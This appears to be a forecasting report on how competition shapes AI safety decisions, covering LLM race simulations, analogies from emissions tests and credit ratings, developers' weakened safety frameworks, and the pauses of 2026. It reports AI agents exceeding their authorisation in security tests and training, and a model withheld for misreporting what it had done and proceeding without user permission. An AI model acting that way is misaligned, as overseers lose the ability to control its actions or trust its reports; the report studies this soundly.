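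A model's instructions can affect its choices more than anything in the race does. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. If a forecaster tells a model to act as a "bold chief executive", the results will therefore mostly reflect the forecaster's own assumption that bold executives take risks.

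Running the simulation many times doesn't solve these problems. A thousand races by GPT-5-nano would give a precise estimate of what GPT-5-nano does, but the narrow spread would make the forecaster overconfident about people. Newer models may do better, but the only way to know is to compare their choices with real launch decisions, and there are few records of those. Until then, language models are more useful for suggesting moves that a forecaster has overlooked than for estimating how likely each move is. Role-playing with human participants is a separate forecasting method with its own track record.

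### Garages that pass polluting cars

Outside the laboratory, car emissions tests offer some of the best evidence that competition can lead firms to break rules. New York State licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Repairs and servicing are worth far more to a garage than the test fee, so it has a reason to illegally pass cars that should fail.

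Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other test facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. About 7% of cars fail, so each additional competitor corresponds to roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise fail.

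Other differences between crowded and isolated areas could in principle explain this, but three comparisons suggest that competition is responsible:

- Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the codes that a car's computer has stored, and the rules made this easier for cars built before 2001. For these cars, each competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 points. For newer cars the effect was close to zero.
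- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition had almost no effect on whether their cars passed.

If competition caused the whole difference, it produced about 40,000 extra passes over the four years. By the same estimate, a car is only half a percentage point more likely to pass at a garage with six competitors nearby than at one with none, so knowing the number of competitors would barely help predict whether a particular car will pass.

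Each additional competitor tends to matter less than the one before. Bennett and colleagues estimated that the first nearby competitor has about three times the average effect. If AI were similar, the arrival of a second leading developer would have changed behaviour much more than that of a sixth.

They also found that new garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. With no competitors nearby, new garages were almost a full percentage point stricter than established ones, and by these estimates they became more lenient only when they had at least five competitors close by. The common suspicion that newcomers cut corners because they have little reputation to lose therefore fits these estimates only in crowded markets. A forecaster shouldn't assume that a new AI company is reckless without looking at how crowded its part of the market is.

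A garage resembles an AI developer only loosely. It tests other people's products, can't cut its prices, and breaks the law when it is lenient, while a developer may be able to shorten its own safety tests legally. Its closest counterpart in AI is an outside company that developers pay to test their models and can replace if they dislike the results. Carmakers are more like AI developers because they make the product being tested. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that measured competition by carmakers' market shares and by the number of similar cars on sale. Fiercer competition led to more cheating among carmakers too.

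### Credit ratings that rise with competition

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, but investors rely on it. For decades, two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business. Then another agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses that variation to compare how Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated borrowers under more and less competition.

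Where Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings were higher by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade (from A− to A, for example) for one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the effect fell to one firm in nine, and the evidence became weaker. For individual bonds, the effect was equivalent to a one-step upgrade for about one bond in 17.

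The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. This effect is much larger than the changes in average ratings would suggest.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. An honest rating may annoy a customer today but protects the agency's future business, which is worth less if rivals will take much of it anyway. Mistakes also take a long time to discover, because many bonds are first rated ten or even 20 years before they fall due.

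The conclusion depends on whether Fitch happened to grow in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tested several versions of this objection and didn't think it explained their results. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) also used Fitch's market share, to test whether agencies inflate ratings to please the firms that pay them or refuse to sacrifice their reputations. The two studies leave the American evidence ambiguous, so the one-in-five figure is not settled.

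Research on other markets is mixed as well. HKUST (2023) describes a study of firms around the world in which global rating agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave governments' debt higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study in which insurance companies' ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market. They also mention evidence that competition improves the work of equity analysts, who make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by the investors who use those predictions.

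These differences suggest that competition is more likely to lower quality when the paying customer doesn't want accuracy and when mistakes stay hidden for years. Some faults in an AI model come to light within days of launch because millions of people use it, and a developer that ignores them will lose customers. A rare failure that could cause a catastrophe can stay hidden much longer, like a bond that defaults in year 15. The credit rating evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about tests for rare dangers than about ordinary reliability.

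### Rushed work in structural biology

The setting most like a release decision is structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Much of the credit goes to whoever publishes a structure first, so scientists must decide how long to keep improving their work when a rival could publish at any time. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied these decisions using the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scores each structure's quality by objective measures.

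Hill and Stein found that structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less focused on publishing first, which supports the view that the race was partly to blame, though important structures might also be harder to get right. They estimate that bringing the low-quality structures up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion for the period since the archive's founding in 1971.

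Losing one of these races hurts a team but doesn't ruin it. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein find that teams beaten to publication are less likely to appear in top journals and receive 21% fewer citations. If the two teams' citations were the whole prize, the winner would get about 56% of it. In one of the examples based on the model by Choi and his co-authors, both firms chose to wait even though the first-mover advantage was larger, at 60%. But those firms faced a large liability if they launched something unsafe, whereas a biologist who publishes a mediocre structure probably loses little. A modest advantage from being first can be enough to make people hurry if they lose almost nothing by doing poor work.

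Like these scientists, an AI developer deciding whether to run another month of tests has to weigh a better result against the chance that a rival gets there first. But a flawed protein structure mostly wastes other researchers' time and money, and someone can redo it. A developer also has more options than a scientist who publishes, such as limiting access to a model or patching it after launch. A similar study of AI developers would be hard to carry out, even if there were thousands of launches to compare, because nobody has a score for the safety of a launch that is as objective as the archive's quality measures.

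### Applying the evidence to one launch

The field studies mostly compare places, industries or projects that have more competition with others that have less. The number of leading AI developers hardly changes between launches, so a forecaster can't directly apply the effect of an extra garage or a growing rating agency to them. The race experiment, by contrast, follows the same players from one decision to the next, and the most informative event in it was a rival's last move. This gives forecasters some reason to watch for a rival dropping a safety test or launching early, and less reason to rely on a developer's general position in the race.

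The evidence is more useful for predicting which corners a company will cut. Garages were lenient about pollution, which harms people other than the car owner, and the agencies' inflated ratings helped the borrowers who paid for them but hurt investors. A bank that uses an AI model for customer service will notice if the model gives its customers wrong answers, and can switch to another developer. It is much less likely to notice, or to leave, if the developer has shortened its tests for whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If AI developers respond to competition as these firms did, they will protect the kinds of safety that paying customers can see and cut back on the kinds that mainly protect everyone else.

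## How well have AI developers kept their safety commitments?

AI developers have made many public promises about safety since 2023. The leading developers have published evidence that they met about three-quarters of one early set. But a company can also change a promise before it has to keep it, and when companies revise their own safety frameworks, they weaken existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthen them.

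### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. The government set no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

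*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored 16 companies on each indicator, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

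The overall average of 53% is too low a base rate for forecasts about a leading developer. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of those ten hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights meant little for them.

How well a commitment is kept depends as much on the type of commitment as on the company. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, with an average of 92%, but half of them got credit without making models that generate either.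 The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not show that the company broke it. The companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep some security arrangements secret. But the scoring was sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies would also have done some of these things without a promise. The 74% therefore roughly indicates how often leading developers can point to something they did, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether they will keep a promise that has become hard to keep.

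### Frameworks that leave room for discretion

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list twelve that published one and six that did not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

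The researchers deliberately set a high standard, so the reasons for the scores matter more to a forecaster than the scores themselves. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise, so its framework barely narrows the forecast. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks are more informative about procedure, since ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they make go/no-go decisions.

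These grades measure what companies wrote, and their conduct can differ. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for hacking ability that xAI had set in a draft framework. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

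### How often do companies weaken their frameworks?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured such changes by comparing 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. For each pair, Zhu listed every commitment in the older version and checked whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the newer one, or moved it to another document. Zhu also listed new commitments.

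A change counts as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its meaning is not. If a change strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

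The comparison covered 710 commitments. Companies made 306 material changes to existing ones, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Leaving out the mixed changes lowers the share to 70%.

It would be easy to misread 75% as the chance that a company will weaken a given promise, but many commitments did not change. The older versions contained roughly 540 commitments in total. By Zhu's counts, about 43% of these were weaker, gone or in another document after one revision, 14% were stronger, and 43% were materially the same. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Individual revisions differed enormously:

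| Revision | Commitments in the older version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Materially unchanged | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 9 | 26 |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 60 | 4 | 0 | 56 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 23 | 11 |
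| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 25 | 57 |

Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 81% of its commitments when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but only 7% in the update five weeks later. Zhu traced that update separately from the 12 pairs. A forecaster should therefore find out whether a company is planning a rewrite or a minor update before using an average. The counts also weight every commitment equally, so replacing the names of three oversight councils with a vague phrase has the same effect on the total as dropping a promise to pause.

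Companies' own announcements are an unreliable guide to these changes. For eight of the 12 pairs, the company published some account of what it had changed. Zhu checked whether a reader of that account alone would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. By this strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, including additions. They mentioned the general subject of about half of these, but did not mention the rest, 30% of all material changes, even in general terms. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, "e.g. 2x". It later dropped the number, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

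Under the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened their commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. If a vague mention is enough, the figures are 33% and 30%. This is reasonable evidence that companies describe weakening changes less precisely than strengthening ones, but little evidence that they omit them more often.

Some of the coding is open to dispute. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first pass with Zhu. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and later re-examined 249 that repeat runs had coded differently. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and largely agreed on which commitments had weakened, putting the share at 77% and 78%, compared with Zhu's 85%. They agreed much less on whether the company had properly announced a change. The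 64% also falls to 49% when counting sections of the framework instead of single commitments. The finding that companies mostly loosen their commitments is therefore better supported than the exact figure for unannounced changes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay launches whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did.

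The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy gave the company a way to avoid a pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve quicker or simpler measures that offered the same level of assurance. Zhu counts this as an unannounced weakening. Anthropic said the update kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and GovAI treats the pause commitment as continuing through version 2.2. They disagree about whether giving a company another way to meet a promise weakens it.

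Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. But it also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors had no equivalent ones, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Anthropic had therefore moved away from the principle in its 2023 footnote well before it dropped the pause.

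It did that on 24 February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving AI that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
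- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when competitive pressure would be greatest. In a later version, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That is some evidence of the company's intentions, but it is not binding.

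Anthropic's main argument was that one company can't control the total risk. If a careful developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, it added that its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the protections more capable models would need were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report's description of the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

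Anthropic spoke more bluntly about competition in the press. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

One critic, thezvi, objected that Anthropic was giving up hard barriers to releasing models and would rely instead on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He gave the company credit for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking its commitments later. Anthropic explained at length why it ended the pause commitment, but Zhu found 27 other changes in the same revision that the company did not identify in its account. One removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

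*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post written in a personal capacity, defends the change. It argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad faith, but it also implies that nobody should have treated the pause as certain.

Nobody can say what Anthropic would have done if its safeguards had fallen short while the old promise was in force and a rival was catching up. It has kept less demanding promises. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for its most capable models, as its policy required, at what it called reasonable cost. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, and in February 2026 it published one for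 Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster can reasonably be more confident that Anthropic will keep promises like these than one that would stop it from launching a model.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals and its shorter tests

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. Zhu classifies this change as a weakening that the company announced.

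OpenAI said it would make an adjustment under the clause only if it had first confirmed that the risks had really changed and concluded that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for forecasting because outsiders can see whether it has happened, while OpenAI judges the other conditions itself.

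Other companies also measure their own risks against those of their rivals. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. With several such rules in force, one careless release could lead several companies to relax their safeguards without breaking their own frameworks. This is another reason not to treat developers' decisions as independent. The Frontier Model Forum counters that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

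A few days before OpenAI published the clause, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to test new models for safety, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

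OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods. This could be true, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of, so they can't fully replace months of open-ended probing. To find out whether quality had suffered, someone would have to compare the results of short and long tests on the same model.

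### Competition, learning or law?

Neither the White House study nor the two studies of frameworks measured competition. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, and Zhu did not record how much pressure a company was under when it revised its framework. Without a comparison between more and less competition, like the one in the garage study, a count of weakened commitments can't show how many the companies would have weakened even without competitive pressure.

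Companies may also loosen a rule because they have learned that it works badly. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because, the company said, the old deadline had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. By Zhu's rules a longer interval is a weaker commitment, but it might produce better tests. A company in a hurry would also want a longer interval, and the text of the policy is consistent with either motive.

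When a company rewords a commitment, it may sometimes only be clarifying what it meant. Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Under the old rule, staff also had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so it may never have been a permanent ban.

New laws can also lead companies to loosen their commitments. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, and says the change aligns with its regulatory obligations. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year, so Microsoft may have relaxed a stricter voluntary promise to match the legal minimum.

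The dates of the changes could help separate these explanations. If companies mostly weakened commitments in the weeks after a rival's launch, that would point to competition. If they did so just before launching a model that would have broken the old rule, that would suggest they were fitting the rules to the model. Zhu's collection contains only 19 pairs of consecutive versions, eight of them Anthropic's, which is too few for a convincing test. Companies' statements about their motives are more direct evidence, but a company that wants to loosen a promise has a reason to blame its rivals.

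For now, forecasters can only start from crude numbers and adjust them. Suppose a leading developer has promised to run a test and publish the result, and will revise its framework once before its next launch. If the promise has a 57% chance of surviving the revision without being weakened, and the company then has a 74% chance of keeping it in a way outsiders can see, the chance of both is 42%. If the revision will be small, like Anthropic's update of April 2026, the promise's chance of surviving is about 93% and the chance of both rises to 69%. Both estimates should be lower if the test is likely to delay the launch. The chance that the company runs the test is higher, because it may do so after dropping the promise or without publishing the result.

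## What do the pauses and withheld models of 2026 show?

Some AI developers had slowed down alone before 2026, although people who expect a race to the bottom often say that none will. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and published the full model nine months later. In 2022 Anthropic trained a first version of Claude and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March. Holding back was fairly easy in both cases, since OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2 and Anthropic had no customers to lose. In 2026 both companies slowed down while they had billions of dollars in sales and rivals close behind.

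### Mythos Preview in April

On 7 April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities, but kept selling its other models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, so the public waited two to three months.

It is hard to say what restricting Mythos cost Anthropic. Amodei has written that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes the passage and replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Neither gives a figure for Mythos.

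### Astra and the August pause

Two events triggered OpenAI's first slowdown. In July, it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their authorisation during a security test. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its model Astra, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI revealed a wider slowdown on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports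 that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that the expanded monitoring, a continuing expense, used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checked.

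OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date for Astra, so the launch may not have been late. On 3 September the company said the model had reached the critical level, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September so many customers were using GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A forecaster who took the 7 August warning as a sign that OpenAI would keep Astra in-house would have been wrong within five weeks.

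### Two decisions in September

On 20 September OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent in training that had exceeded its authorisation. Mint reports that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It kept selling its existing models and, going by the dates Gangwar gives, launched two new ones, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the pause.

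OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it used teams of agents to attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company also decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it had better safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the pause as a real competitive disadvantage.

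OpenAI's decision not to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, became public on 28 September, while that pause was still in force. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at complex work and less likely to give up. It was also less reliable in reporting what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission. OpenAI held it back because of these faults, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

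OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept working on the underlying model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the company hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. By 18 November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it above Google's newest model. A forecast of an improved Astra by the end of November would therefore have been right, even though GPT-6.1 Astra did not launch in October as one might have predicted.

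### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

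Anthropic is using the delay to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). It had already moved dozens of staff from training and related teams to safety and security, and is now moving well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller-scale research continues.

Reports of Anthropic's launch delays differ. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today describes the postponement of some of them until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. The difference matters for forecasting Anthropic's next launch, because under the second description the company could launch a new model in December without contradicting itself. Amodei called the delays "costly" but gave no amount.

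### Did rivals slow down too?

No rival announced a matching pause within weeks of any of these decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, a little over two weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Amodei published an essay in September calling for the industry to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, points out that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

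These launches are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model released in October has usually been in development for months. Google could have cut back its training in September and still released all four, with the gap showing up in its 2027 launches. But there is direct evidence that at least one of OpenAI's rivals was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

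Rivals also had little chance to match OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in August after the fact, and it disclosed the September incident on 25 September, six days before resuming training. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, described earlier, a firm has reason to stop first only if its rival will notice and follow before it is too late. By that logic, a pause that nobody hears about until it is nearly over can't lead anyone else to stop. Anthropic's delay is a better test because it was announced at least a month before it was due to end. OpenAI published a proposal for shared safety standards on the same day, but that doesn't count as matching the delay.

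Developers have been quicker to copy each other's safeguards. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promptly promised the same for OpenAI. thezvi says that neither company has fully delivered, partly because such access exposes trade secrets. Still, forecasters have more reason to expect imitation when a developer adopts a new safeguard than when one postpones a training run.

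### Incidents and earlier commitments

One explanation for the slowdowns is that a problem or an earlier promise outweighed competitive pressure. OpenAI's August pause fits this explanation well. According to Forlini, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. OpenAI paused even before it was sure that Astra had reached that level.

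OpenAI's September pause also partly followed a rule. Under procedures it had announced a month earlier, staff had 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. If the alert on 20 September had top priority, staff paused the run about two hours late. The rule did not require the wider halt that followed, in which OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Someone who knew the rule could have predicted that OpenAI would stop the run, but not the wider halt.

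To see whether incidents predict pauses, we also have to count the incidents that led to no pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several occasions on which developers disclosed that their models had exceeded their authorisation. Adding OpenAI's incident of 20 September gives five cases:

| Developer | Date of disclosure | Announced a training pause within a month? |
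|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Yes |
| Anthropic | 30 July | No |
| Meta | 5 August | No |
| Google | 18 September | No |
| OpenAI | 25 September | Yes |

Pauses followed two of the five disclosures, and both pauses were OpenAI's. With Laplace's correction for small samples, the estimated chance of a pause after the next such disclosure is 75% for OpenAI and 20% for the other developers. Pooling all the developers gives an estimate of 43%.

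The 75% is probably too high. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and OpenAI obviously hasn't paused training that many times. The two incidents in the table were unusual. The July incident was the most serious and most public, while the September one happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls and involved a model still in training. A better forecast would use only incidents like these, but it would be based on just two cases.

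The incidents also differed in ways that make it hard to isolate the effect of OpenAI's commitment. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause, and it did not pause after its July disclosure. We would expect this if promises matter, but also if Anthropic's incident was less serious.

Even where an incident clearly led to a pause, it may be too generous to say that the incident outweighed competitive pressure. A pause can also protect a company's business, as when an airline grounds its planes after a crash. Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June, and another serious incident could have brought more lawsuits and driven customers away. The head of Hugging Face, the AI company affected in July, told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do was elementary. On this view, OpenAI was mostly repairing a system it couldn't safely run, and a rival in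 the same position would have had similar reasons to stop.

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone the training run doesn't fit the explanation. Amodei says no incident prompted it, and Anthropic had no binding commitment to do it. General alarm about rogue agents may have contributed, but it had been building since July and can't explain why Anthropic acted in November.

### Were the delays too short to cost much?

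A sceptic could argue that none of the pauses tested the rule, because a company loses little by stopping for two weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Both companies kept selling models throughout, so they risked future products rather than current revenue.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six months to a year. If Anthropic led an American rival by three months, six weeks would be nearly half of that lead. Six weeks would be about 23% of a six-month lead over a Chinese rival, or about 12% of a one-year lead. These figures assume that the launch is delayed by the full six weeks, but Anthropic may make up some of the time because its smaller-scale research continues. However, Anthropic is also progressing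 faster than before, which makes a delay more serious. If it is now improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, losing six weeks of work means losing about as much progress as 12 weeks would have produced then.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, so it is difficult to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. Other news could have moved the price, though, and investors may have cared more about the rest of Amodei's essay, which proposed new laws for the industry.

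Less visible measures may slow development more than the pauses do. If half the computing in OpenAI's training runs goes to activity that it monitors, a 20% overhead on that half adds 10% to the computing the runs need. Over a year, that is about five weeks of computing, more than the two pauses combined. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a drive to improve security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A forecaster who counts only announced pauses will miss most of the slowdown.

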